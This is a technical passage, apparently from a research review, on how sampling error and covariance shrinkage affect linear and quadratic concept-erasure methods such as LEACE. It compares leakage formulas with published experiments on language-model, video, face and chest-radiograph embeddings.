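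ξᵢ = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ,

the true variance along the i-th sample eigenvector. This involves the unknown Σ, but in the limit of large d and n it becomes a function of the sample eigenvalues alone. Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, gave the first analytical formula for the adjustment, where earlier methods had to solve equations numerically. Ledoit and Wolf report that it handles 10,000 dimensions and more, and samples smaller than the dimension. Burda and Jarosz extend nonlinear shrinkage to correlated samples and provide a Python library for it, which makes their version more suitable for runs of tokens.

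The same eigenvalues are also optimal for the edit if the direction of δ̂ is unrelated to the eigenvectors. Suppose the eraser divides the i-th component of δ̂ by some number tᵢ. The cross terms between eigenvectors then average out, and the within-class variance of the score is proportional to

Σᵢ (ξᵢ/tᵢ²) / (Σᵢ 1/tᵢ)².

This is smallest when tᵢ is proportional to ξᵢ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Nonlinear Shrinkage of the Covariance Matrix for Portfolio Selection* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2017) proves that its nonlinear estimator is asymptotically optimal for choosing portfolios, which is the same minimization. A concept concentrated in high- or low-variance directions breaks the assumption, so a tuned ridge could still do better.

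Nonlinear shrinkage should start from the within-class covariance. It adjusts each eigenvalue separately, which does not preserve the exact δ̂δ̂ᵀ term in the total covariance, so shrinking the total covariance no longer gives the same eraser as shrinking the within-class covariance.

### A few dimensions with very large variance

The target mI depends on the average variance m, which a few dimensions can dominate. Adding ten dimensions of variance 1,000 to the worked case raises m from 0.11 to 10, although the original 1,000 dimensions have not changed. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest becomes 100,000, similar to the 91,000 that Jin and colleagues found in one set of video-model features.

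The damage is greatest when the user fixes the shrinkage weight in advance. With α = 0.1, the equivalent ridge rises from 0.012 to 1.1, more than the variance of any original dimension. For the low-variance concept, the gap left to a frozen readout rises from 13 to 48 per cent.

The Ledoit–Wolf formula partly compensates by lowering α from 0.064 to 0.0056, because the ten dimensions also make the eigenvalues much more unequal. Even so, λ rises nearly eightfold, to 0.057. The gap left for the low-variance concept grows from 12 to 17 per cent, and the inflation of its edit grows from 1.2 to 1.5. These figures assume Gaussian data. If the large dimensions also have heavy tails, B̂ grows and the formula shrinks more.

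A user can detect the problem by converting α to λ and comparing λ with the median variance of the coordinates. The mean variance is unsuitable for this comparison because the outliers distort it.

### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

When the sample covariance is invertible, LEACE makes the equivalent edit after any invertible linear change of coordinates. This property is called *affine equivariance*, and regularizing the covariance towards the identity removes it.

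Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the covariance map. Changing coordinates to z = Aᵀx changes the covariance from Σ to AᵀΣA, so an equivariant method f must satisfy f(AᵀΣA) = Aᵀf(Σ)A. The sample covariance satisfies this condition, but OAS shrinkage and eigenvalue floors generally do not, because they use an identity matrix that stays the same when the coordinates change. Their theorem concerns iterative erasers, but the same condition on the matrix applies to LEACE.

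In the eight-point example, changing the units of one coordinate changes the regularized eraser. With λ = 1, the eraser sets the first coordinate to x₂/3. Multiplying x₂ by 10, fitting the eraser with the same λ, and converting back to the original units gives 0.498x₂, which is nearly the LEACE result. Dividing x₂ by 10 instead gives 0.010x₂, which is nearly the Mean Projection result. Unregularized LEACE gives x₂/2 in all three cases.

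Rotating the coordinates causes no problem, because the identity matrix is the same in every rotated coordinate system. Rescaling them matters in practice because many neural networks multiply each coordinate by a learned gain between layers, and fitting the same ridge eraser just before or just after that multiplication gives two different edits. A published ridge or shrinkage weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what scaling its users applied. Jin and colleagues likewise caution that OAS and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage reduce estimation problems without establishing one covariance as the right geometry for a concept.

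### Diagonal targets

Shrinking towards the diagonal of Σ̂ instead of mI removes the dependence on units. The estimator keeps each coordinate's sample variance and reduces only the correlations. This is the same as dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation, shrinking the resulting correlation matrix towards the identity, and converting back. A coordinate with a huge variance then has no effect on how much the others shrink.

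Estimating the diagonal is comparatively easy. With 2,000 samples, each variance has a standard error of about 3 per cent, regardless of the number of dimensions. In the worked case, full shrinkage to the diagonal would give almost exactly the true within-class covariance, leave 11 per cent of the gap for both concepts and cause almost no inflation. That test is too favourable because the true covariance there is diagonal. Real representations have correlated coordinates, and strong diagonal shrinkage discards those correlations. The outlier problem also returns if the high-variance directions are mixtures of many coordinates, because diagonal shrinkage is equivariant to rescaling but not to rotation.

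The strong limit also differs from Mean Projection, because the reading vector becomes δ̂ with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance, so some whitening always remains. Pourahmadi (2011), in *Covariance Estimation*, surveys other structured targets and estimators. Several, such as those that set correlations between distant variables to zero, require the variables to have an order, as in a time series. The coordinates of a representation have no such order, so a diagonal target is the more natural choice.

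### Choosing the strength by cross-validation

*Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (Tong, Hu and colleagues, 2018) chooses the shrinkage strength by leaving out one point at a time. It estimates the covariance from the other points and measures the squared Frobenius distance between that estimate and yyᵀ, where y is the omitted point. On average, this distance is smallest when the estimate equals the true covariance. For the ordinary sample covariance, the best weights have a closed form, so there is no need to refit the model n times. The method accepts general targets, including diagonal ones, and does not assume Gaussian data.

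The criterion is still Frobenius loss, with the drawbacks already described. It would be more direct to cross-validate the eraser itself, fitting δ̂ and the reading vector for each candidate λ on part of the labelled data and measuring the edit on the rest. This automatically accounts for where the concept lies and for any heavy tails. If tokens are correlated, the split should keep each document whole, because neighbouring tokens on opposite sides would make the held-out data resemble the fitting data.

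The total held-out edit is a misleading criterion, though, because its between-class part is proportional to f², so an eraser can lower it by removing less of the concept. In the worked case with a low-variance concept, minimizing the total edit selects λ ≈ 0.035 and leaves 15 per cent of the gap, while minimizing only the within-class part selects λ ≈ 0.016 and leaves 13 per cent. The within-class criterion requires labels for the held-out points, because the user has to subtract each class's mean score before computing the variance.

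If a particular frozen readout matters, the user can also measure its remaining gap on the held-out points. Tuning λ against a retrained probe makes less sense, because an optimal probe's performance does not depend on λ.

### Estimating the covariance from unlabelled data

The total covariance does not depend on the labels, so someone with 800 labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled ones could estimate δ̂ from the labelled examples and Σ from the unlabelled ones. At 768 dimensions, this reduces the error factor 1/(1−γ) from 25 to 1.008, apparently without any need for shrinkage.

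Estimating the total covariance from the unlabelled pool instead of the labelled sample turns the reading vector towards the errors in δ̂. The labelled sample's covariance contains the term p(1−p)δ̂δ̂ᵀ, built from the same δ̂ that the eraser removes, so this term changes only the length of the reading vector. The pool's covariance instead contains p(1−p)δδᵀ, where δ is the true difference. Whitening with it reduces the weight on the true concept direction but not on the errors in δ̂.

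The formula for f gives the size of the effect. With M equal to the true total covariance and ν = 4d/n, the fraction of the gap left is

ν / (ν + Δ²/(1 + p(1−p)Δ²)).

With the true within-class covariance, the fraction of the gap left would be ν/(ν+Δ²). When ν is small, the total covariance leaves about 1 + p(1−p)Δ² times as much, or five times as much for balanced classes and Δ = 4. With the 800 labelled examples above, the gap left to a frozen readout rises from 19 per cent for ordinary LEACE to 55 per cent. The inflation of the within-class edit falls from 25 to 1.8, in part because the edit removes less of the concept.

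Subtracting p(1−p)δ̂δ̂ᵀ from the unlabelled covariance again changes only the length of the reading vector, so it does not help. The custodian needs an estimate of the within-class covariance. A large pool of people with the same label would provide one if both classes have the same covariance. Otherwise, the custodian can predict labels for the pool and subtract each predicted class's mean. This removes most of the unwanted term when the predictions are accurate, which is also when the term is large enough to matter.

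## Erasers that must match covariances as well as means

Linear guardedness allows two classes to have different covariances. If both classes have mean zero but one has variance 4 and the other variance 1, a linear probe learns nothing, while a threshold on x² separates many of the points. To stop this attack, an eraser must equalise the class covariances as well as the means, so errors in the covariance estimates weaken the guarantee itself.

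Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend guardedness to polynomial attackers in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. If every moment up to order N is the same in all classes, no polynomial of degree N beats the best constant predictor under a convex loss. The proof reuses the Jensen argument, which still applies because a polynomial's average prediction within a class depends only on that class's moments. For N = 2, the condition is equal means and covariances. Their eraser, *quadratic LEACE*, meets this condition with the smallest possible edit and is meant to stop classifiers that use squares and products of coordinates.

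Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive a closely related map for steering. It moves one class onto the mean and covariance of the other and leaves the other unchanged. The map is meant to counter *bias by neighbours*, the tendency of inputs with the same label to lie close together even after linear erasure. They prove that after steering, two inputs from the same class are on average as far apart, in squared distance, as two from different classes. Once the means agree, these averages are 2tr(Σ₁) and tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀), so the result requires only equal total variances, not equal covariances. Matching the full covariances also stops quadratic attackers, by the theorem of Quirke and Belrose, although Singh and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

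### The map between two Gaussian classes

Let class 1 have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and class 0 have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The steering map for class 1 is

T(x) = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^{-1/2}(Σ₁^{1/2}Σ₀Σ₁^{1/2})^{1/2}Σ₁^{-1/2}.

Multiplying out confirms that AΣ₁A = Σ₀. When the two covariances share their eigenvectors, A rescales the data along each eigenvector by the ratio of the standard deviations in that direction, so it would halve the deviations of the class with variance 4. For Gaussian classes, this is the *optimal transport* map, which turns the first distribution into the second with the least mean squared movement.

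The moment constraints allow more than one choice of A, because Σ₀^{1/2}QΣ₁^{-1/2} satisfies them for every orthogonal matrix Q. The minimum-movement requirement selects A from these candidates, as Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Suppression to Repair* without assuming that the data are Gaussian. Singh and colleagues incorrectly state in their proof that the moment constraints alone determine A.

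Quadratic LEACE moves every class to a compromise between them. The common mean is the overall mean, and the common covariance C solves

C = Σ_c p_c (C^{1/2}Σ_cC^{1/2})^{1/2},

where p_c is the share of class c. In one dimension, the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the class standard deviations, or 1.5 for balanced classes with variances 4 and 1. If the class covariances are equal, A is the identity and only a shift remains, which is the edit that Oracle LEACE makes.

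Both methods choose the map according to the input's class, so they need the label, or a prediction of it, for every new input.

### Two samples from the same covariance

Suppose the true class covariances are equal. The correct map is then a pure shift, but the sample covariances Ŝ₁ and Ŝ₀ still differ by chance, and the fitted map corrects that difference as if it were real. Each estimate also uses only its own class, so with balanced classes the ratio of dimensions to samples within a class is 2γ.

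A useful measure of the discrepancy is the spread of the eigenvalues of Ŝ₁^{-1/2}Ŝ₀Ŝ₁^{-1/2}, one sample covariance whitened by the other. All of them would be 1 if the estimates were exact. Random matrix theory has a counterpart of the Marchenko–Pastur law for this case, often called the Wachter law. With y₁ = d/n₁ below 1 and y₀ = d/n₀, the eigenvalues lie between

((1 − h)/(1 − y₁))² and ((1 + h)/(1 − y₁))², where h = √(y₁ + y₀ − y₁y₀).

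Even with ten samples per dimension, split equally between the classes, the range is 0.25 to 4, so the fitted map treats some directions as though one class had four times the variance of the other.

A rare class makes this worse. Suppose that, in 768 dimensions, He and colleagues' chest radiographs had the same true covariance with and without a tube. Whitening the sample covariance of the images without a tube using the sample covariance of the 1,423 images with one would give eigenvalues from 0.30 to 14.4. Nearly all of that spread comes from the smaller group.

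When a class has no more samples than dimensions, its sample covariance has no inverse, so the formula for A cannot be applied. *Spectral Shrinkage of Gaussian Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) states that an optimal linear map exists in this case only when the source covariance has at least the rank of the target. Such a map therefore cannot carry a class of 170 images onto a larger class that spans all 768 dimensions. A map exists in the other direction, but it flattens the larger class into at most 169 dimensions.

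### How the correction creates leakage

Work in within-class units, where both true covariances are the identity, and write Ŝ₁ = I + E₁ and Ŝ₀ = I + E₀. For small errors, A is approximately I + (E₀ − E₁)/2. New inputs from class 1 then have covariance

A² ≈ I + (E₀ − E₁),

while those from class 0 still have covariance I. The map has created a difference between the classes where none existed. Quadratic LEACE splits the correction between the classes, but the difference on new data is again E₀ − E₁.

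To see what an attacker gains, let G be the difference in class covariances on new data. A quadratic score xᵀBx puts the class averages tr(BG) apart and has variance of about 2tr(B²). The best choice is B = G, which gives a squared separation of ‖G‖²/2. Each of the d² entries of E₁ has variance of about 1/n₁, and likewise for E₀, so the average of ‖G‖² is

N = d²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

or 4d²/n for balanced classes. The table shows the best attacker's accuracy in 768 dimensions when the true covariances are equal. It treats the quadratic score as Gaussian, which is reasonable for a sum over hundreds of directions.

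| γ | Fitting samples | Eigenvalues of one sample covariance whitened by the other | Accuracy, means matched | Accuracy, means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,680 | 0.25 to 4.0 | 62% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 76,800 | 0.67 to 1.50 | 54% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 768,000 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 51% | 73% |
| 0.0001 | 7,680,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 50% | 58% |

With 100 samples per dimension, matching the covariances raises the best attacker's accuracy from 54 to 97 per cent. An attacker who must learn the difference from as many labelled examples as the custodian had would still reach about 92 per cent. Limiting the advantage over chance to one percentage point takes about 800d² samples, or 470 million in 768 dimensions. For a linear attacker, the same limit takes 1.2 million.

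The spurious part of the steering map also makes the edit larger. If the variance is 1 in every direction, this part moves points of class 1 by a mean squared distance of about γd, which is 7.7 at γ = 0.01. For comparison, the squared shift for a concept with Δ = 4 is about 16.

When the true covariances differ, the fitted map removes the true difference but leaves the noise. Let H be the true difference in within-class units. To first order, matching reduces quadratic leakage only if ‖H‖² is greater than N.

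### What shrinkage trades away

Regularizing a linear eraser leaves the fitted class means equal. When an eraser must also match covariances, the sample covariances are part of the constraint. If it uses shrunken versions of them, it matches the shrunken matrices to each other and leaves the actual covariances of the fitting sample unequal. However, sampling noise then has less effect on how the eraser transforms new data.

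The pooled within-class covariance Ŝ is a natural target, because it keeps everything the classes have in common. Replace each class covariance by

M_c = (1−β)Ŝ_c + βŜ.

The estimated difference between the classes shrinks by the factor 1−β. At β = 0 the map matches the fitting sample exactly, and at β = 1 it is a pure shift. On new data, the remaining covariance difference is approximately βH + (1−β)(E₀ − E₁), with an average squared size of

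β²‖H‖² + (1−β)²N.

This is smallest at β = N/(N + ‖H‖²), where it equals N‖H‖²/(N + ‖H‖²). The minimum has the same form as the linear leakage, with ‖H‖² in place of the squared separation and N in place of ν. The linear eraser attains that leakage without tuning because it depends only on the direction of δ̂. A covariance-matching map uses the full size of the estimated difference, so it attains its minimum only with the right β.

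Suppose the class variances are 1.1 and 0.9 in 500 of 768 directions and equal in the rest, so ‖H‖² is 20. With 76,800 balanced samples, N is 30.7 and the best β is 0.61. The best attacker's accuracy is 94 per cent if the eraser matches only the means, 97 per cent if it matches the sample covariances fully, and 89 per cent at the best β. Shrinkage avoids the harm from full matching and protects somewhat better than matching only the means, but the attacker is still correct most of the time.

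A custodian can estimate β by whitening Ŝ₁ − Ŝ₀ with the pooled covariance and dividing N by the squared size of the result, capping the ratio at 1. This works when n is much larger than d and the data are roughly Gaussian. Heavy tails make the true noise larger than N, so the estimate shrinks too little. The pooled target also keeps a rare class's covariance invertible as long as the whole sample is large enough. If the sample is too small, adding a ridge to the pooled matrix restores invertibility without adding a difference between the classes.

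Zhao and colleagues edit the internal states of models that describe images, moving states associated with invented objects towards the distribution of states from accurate descriptions. They shrink each class covariance towards its own average variance times the identity, and add a small constant to every eigenvalue. If the average variance is similar in both classes, this is close to adding a common ridge λ, which multiplies the correction along a direction of variance s by about s/(s+λ). The correction therefore keeps nearly all its noise in high-variance directions, while in low-variance directions it loses real differences along with the noise. By contrast, pooled shrinkage reduces the correction equally in all directions and does not depend on the units of the coordinates.

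They also fit the map in a low-dimensional subspace, which probably matters more because N grows with the square of the dimension. They used 5,000 description pairs. With that many independent examples per class, N would be about 6,700 for 4,096 dimensions but only 1 for 50 dimensions. The two classes describe the same images, so the errors in their covariances may partly cancel, which would reduce the noise further.

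*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divides each class into clusters and derives a map that uses a covariance for every cluster. In practice, it avoids matching covariances by replacing this map with shifts between cluster means, partly because large covariance matrices are noisy. Each shift corresponds to β = 1.

For two Gaussians with the same mean, the squared *Bures–Wasserstein distance* is the mean squared distance that points move under the optimal transport map between them. The Frobenius loss behind the usual shrinkage formulas does not measure this movement. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) evaluates shrinkage estimators by the Bures–Wasserstein distance, but it compares one estimate with one true covariance, whereas the leakage here depends on the difference between two estimates.

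### What the experiments measured

Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on erased data and measured how hard the classes were to learn. Their measure, the *description length*, is the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size, so a higher value means slower learning. They report these values for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after standardising each pixel.

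| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Quadratic LEACE | Label-free version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |

Quadratic LEACE slowed the two simpler networks most, but it made the classes far easier for ConvNeXt to learn, which Quirke and Belrose call *backfiring*. Pixel values lie in a box, and the eraser applies a different affine map to each class. This slants the box differently for each class, and a flexible network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

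CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions. At that ratio, Gaussian classes with identical true covariances would give whitened eigenvalues from 0.04 to 25, so the class maps are probably very noisy. This noise is not an obvious cause of backfiring, because if the eraser was fitted on the same training images, their class covariances were equal after erasure and the networks had no second-moment difference to learn from.

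The label-free version first applies LEACE, then projects out the directions in which a class covariance differs most from the average. It cannot backfire, because it treats every input alike. An error in its estimated covariances can make it delete the wrong direction, but cannot create a difference between classes whose true covariances are equal. However, the method leaves some of the quadratic information in place, and on ConvNeXt and Swin it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did.

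Singh and colleagues tested their map on the biographies dataset, steering male biographies towards female ones. They used a small neural network, 96.8 per cent accurate on development data, to predict which biographies to move. They then trained a profession classifier and measured the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession it identified correctly.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
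|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Covariance matching reduced the gap most in all three models and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points compared with no edit. The Llama vectors were first reduced to 768 dimensions with PCA, which also makes the class covariances easier to estimate.

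The benefit of also matching covariances disappeared in Singh and colleagues' experiment on tweets in two American English dialects. Matching only the means gave a smaller gap between dialects in seven of ten settings, and sentiment accuracy at least as high in all ten. Noisy covariance estimates could explain this, but so could the two dialects having similar true covariances. Varying the number of fitting samples would help distinguish these explanations, but they did not do this.

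Quirke and Belrose did not either, and they also used no shrinkage. Neither paper measures on held-out data how a quadratic attacker's success changes with the size of the fitting sample. Shrinkage towards a pooled covariance appears to be untested in published erasers.

A last experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that a class-specific map can increase a model's prediction error when applied to the wrong inputs. They steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, applying the map only to internal states closer to the toxic mean. The share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 25 to 16 per cent with mean matching and to 9 per cent with covariance matching. Applying the covariance-matching map to every state lowered the share to 3 per cent, but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.6 to 54.0 on ordinary Wikipedia text. Applying mean matching to every state raised perplexity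 only to 23.65.

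## Experiments that test erasers on new data

An attacker trained on the eraser's fitting sample learns only a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on any test set, however much of the concept remains. Jin et al. ran this check and got 0.500. He et al. trained and scored a linear probe on the fitting data for 85 pairs of labels and four image encoders, and also got 0.5 every time. These results confirm that the code works, but they don't test the guarantee on held-out data.

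### Keeping three samples apart

Reusing the eraser's fitting data to train or test the attacker hides leakage.

| Attacker's training data | Attacker's test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting sample | New data | Exactly 0.5 |
| New data | Fitting sample | About 0.5 |
| Half of the fitting sample | The other half | Below 0.5 |
| New data | Different new data | Measures the held-out guarantee |

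In the second row, the test points are the ones whose class means the eraser equalised, so every linear score has the same average in both classes. The third row is misleading in a more surprising way. The class means agree over the whole fitting sample, so any difference between them in one half is matched by an opposite difference in the other. The attacker learns the difference from one half and is tested on the other, where the sign is reversed.

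The size of this effect follows from the earlier Gaussian model. In a balanced sample, the difference within each half has a squared length of about 4γ in within-class units. An attacker who knows the within-class covariance would therefore have an AUROC of Φ(−√(2γ)) on the other half, which is 0.33 at γ = 0.1. A researcher who reverses any score below 0.5 would read this as an AUROC of 0.67.

Both studies avoid these problems by splitting their data into eraser, attacker and test sets. They also keep related inputs in the same set. Jin and colleagues group images by source video, and He and colleagues group them by person. Otherwise an attacker could succeed by recognising a video or face it had already seen, which would overstate what it had learned about the concept.

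### A synthetic concept with a known direction

Jin and colleagues drew points with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and labelled each point by the sign of its first coordinate. They fitted Mean Projection on balanced samples of 100 to 8,000 points, trained a logistic attacker on 2,000 fresh points, and tested it on another 2,000. They repeated this with ten random seeds. For comparison, they used a *population oracle*, which makes the correct edit by setting the first coordinate to zero.

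At every sample size, the attacker's AUROC was 0.499 after the oracle's edit and above chance after Mean Projection. The signal that remains after Mean Projection comes from error in the estimated mean difference. It does not mean that the concept occupies several directions, because the oracle removes only one and leaves the attacker at chance.

The test also rules out the covariance estimate as the cause. The true covariance here is the identity, which Mean Projection uses, so even a perfect shrinkage method could only turn LEACE into Mean Projection. With 1,000 fitting points, the attacker still reached 0.754.

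The leakage formula can be compared with the measurements at all five sample sizes. The class means differ by 2√(2/π) along the first coordinate, where the within-class variance is 1 − 2/π, so Δ² is 7.0. The table gives three calculated values beside each measurement. Two are for an attacker with 2,000 training points, one assuming the attacker estimates the within-class covariance without regularization and the other assuming the attacker knows it. The last column is for an attacker with unlimited data. Estimating the covariance multiplies the attacker's squared separation by 1 − 1,024/2,000, or 0.49.

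| Fitting points | γ | Measured AUROC | Attacker estimates covariance | Attacker knows covariance | Unlimited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.881 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.754 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.683 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.622 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.572 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Every measurement falls between the two calculations for 2,000 training points. This is plausible because the logistic attacker had to estimate everything from data, but used a weight penalty that reduces the effect of estimation error. Exact agreement is unlikely because the classes are not Gaussian.

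The attacker's sample size matters as much as the eraser's. With 8,000 fitting points, the measured AUROC of 0.572 looks close to chance, but an attacker with unlimited data would reach about 0.69. A published AUROC is hard to interpret if we don't know how many examples the attacker had.

### Hand contact in video-model features

The same authors tested LEACE on features from V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing content in videos. Each image or clip gave a vector of 1,024 numbers. In the first dataset, 100DOH, the concept was whether a hand was touching something. In the second, TouchMoment, it was whether a clip ended at the moment of touch or half a second earlier. They estimated the covariance with OAS shrinkage and used five different three-way splits of the data.

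The table compares their results with the leakage formula for an attacker with unlimited data. The value of Δ in the formula comes from the AUROC before erasure, assuming the classes are Gaussian. That AUROC was 0.885 for 100DOH and 0.944 for TouchMoment.

| Dataset | Fitting examples | γ | Measured AUROC after LEACE | Formula, unlimited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100DOH | 100 | 10.2 | 0.876 | 0.88 |
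| 100DOH | 6,000 | 0.17 | 0.647 | 0.70 |
| TouchMoment | 100 | 10.2 | 0.927 | 0.93 |
| TouchMoment | 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.626 | 0.74 |

An eraser fitted on 100 examples made the class means of those examples exactly equal, but it removed almost nothing that a new attacker could use. When the eraser was fitted on thousands of examples, the attacker still did clearly better than chance. The standard deviation across the five splits was below 0.014 at the largest sample sizes.

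The formula predicts AUROC well for small samples but overestimates it for large ones. As in the synthetic test, the attacker's limited training data can explain the gap, because a weak remaining signal is harder to find. The close match at 100 examples is only weak evidence for the formula, because the eraser removes almost nothing at that size and any reasonable formula would predict an AUROC close to the value before erasure.

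### Faces

He and colleagues fitted LEACE to much larger samples. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", and computed 768-dimensional embeddings with four encoders. Their main experiment used 161,840 images of 8,142 people in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They split the remaining images 80/20 between the eraser and the attacker, and set aside a tenth of each part for validation. That left about 93,200 images to fit the eraser and 23,300 to train the attacker, so γ is 0.008.

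On test images, the linear attacker's AUROC averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same erased embeddings. Linear guardedness protects only against linear attackers, so fitting the eraser on more data would not stop the neural network.

For a strong concept, the leakage formula depends only on γ and on how common the attribute is. The attacker had a quarter as many examples as the eraser, so it can achieve about a fifth of the maximum squared separation.

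| Share of images with the attribute | Formula, unlimited attacker | Formula, attacker with 23,300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The measured averages are roughly the right size but somewhat higher than the formula gives for common attributes with this attacker. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but each person appears in about 20 of them. Photographs of the same person resemble one another, so they supply less information than the same number of photographs of different people. For an attribute present in 20 per cent of images, this resemblance would explain the measured range if it reduced the effective size of both samples by a factor of 1.8 to 3.6.

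Some of the excess over the formula may come from other departures from the model rather than from a badly estimated direction. He and colleagues point out that equal class means do not force the AUROC of a linear score to 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking. Two classes with the same mean but differently shaped distributions can give a value above or below 0.5.

### Chest radiographs

The chest-radiograph experiment used the same splits, with about 11,100 images to fit the eraser, so γ was 0.07. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which only about 820 of the fitting images showed. This raises ν, the sampling error in the mean difference, to 1.0. With these values, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of 0.76 for a linear attacker. He et al. report 0.804, but their attacker could also be a neural network, so this figure does not test the formula.

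Their results for attackers who know the diagnosis are more informative. A collapsed lung appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without. Suppose a linear score on the erased embeddings is still higher for collapsed lungs. The average scores with and without a tube can then be equal only if, among patients with the same diagnosis, images with a tube score lower. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to infer whether a tube is present. This leakage would remain even if the custodian knew the true means and covariance.

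He and colleagues designed their variant, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), to remove the difference within each diagnosis. To separate sampling error from the effect just described, they fitted both erasers in two ways. In the main setting, the test images came from new patients. In the second, the fitting sample included the test images but still excluded the attacker's training images. Each table cell below gives the linear attacker's AUROC among patients without a collapsed lung, then among those with one.

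| Encoder | LEACE, new patients | LEACE, test images in fit | TC-LEACE, new patients | TC-LEACE, test images in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.608 / 0.604 | 0.564 / 0.530 | 0.651 / 0.594 | 0.502 / 0.483 |
| DINOv2 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.666 / 0.585 | 0.539 / 0.507 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.600 / 0.576 | 0.560 / 0.526 | 0.635 / 0.575 | 0.497 / 0.496 |

Including the test images brought TC-LEACE close to chance, so most of its leakage to new patients came from sampling error. Some of LEACE's leakage remained, as expected, since LEACE equalises only the overall means. The smaller differences are uncertain, because when He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis, their attack on RAD-DINO embeddings still reached 0.578 at the 97.5th percentile.

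On new patients without a collapsed lung, TC-LEACE leaked more than LEACE with all three encoders. TC-LEACE targets the right mean difference for this group, but the estimate came from only about 100 images with a tube, which was too few. This sample gives a ν of about 7.9, compared with 1.7 for patients with a collapsed lung.

As a separate check, He and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a linear diagnosis classifier should lose if guardedness held exactly on new data. For pairs of images that differ in tube status, the calculated contribution to the drop in AUROC was 0.153, and the measured one was 0.128. When the calculation included the mean difference that remained on new data, its error fell to 0.002. In simulations with about 31 samples per dimension, the same correction reduced errors of 0.017–0.029 to 0.001–0.003. Incomplete erasure therefore let the classifier keep some of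 the accuracy it would have lost under exact erasure.

### Fitting the eraser on the released data

The second setting suggests that custodians could fit the eraser on exactly the embeddings that they will release, which makes guardedness hold exactly for the release as a whole but gives an attacker who knows the labels of some released records something to exploit. If the class means differ in the records that the attacker knows, they must differ in the opposite direction in the rest, so the attacker can train a probe on the known records and reverse its scores on the others.

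In the Gaussian model, an attacker who knows a fraction f of the labels in a balanced release achieves a squared separation of about

4γf/(1−f)

on the remaining records. At γ = 0.1, knowing half the labels gives an AUROC of 0.67, and knowing a tenth gives 0.56. The attack requires knowing that the eraser was fitted on the release. He and colleagues kept the attacker's images out of the fit, so their experiment does not test it.

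### The original LEACE experiments

The first LEACE experiments were designed to compare its side effects with those of earlier erasers, not to test it on new data. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and found that logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. They do not describe a separate sample for this classifier. If it was trained on the biographies used to fit the eraser, its chance accuracy follows from the algebra, regardless of how well the eraser generalises.

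The results for predicting professions do not depend on that algebra. After erasure, accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent and the gap to 0.158. Gender differences within professions may explain the wider gap, because they remain even when the overall means for men and women are equal.

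A second test erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. This matters for interpretability because deleting hundreds of dimensions can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the concept. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. Erasure had its largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with iterative nullspace projection.

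In the language-model experiment, Belrose and colleagues fitted erasers for every layer on 2²² tokens and measured the models' prediction loss on 2²² new tokens. They compared LEACE with Spectral Attribute Removal, the multiclass counterpart of Mean Projection. In all seven models, the loss was higher with Spectral Attribute Removal than with LEACE, by 0.60 to 1.51 bits per byte. Removing random directions instead raised the loss by at most 0.09 bits per byte.

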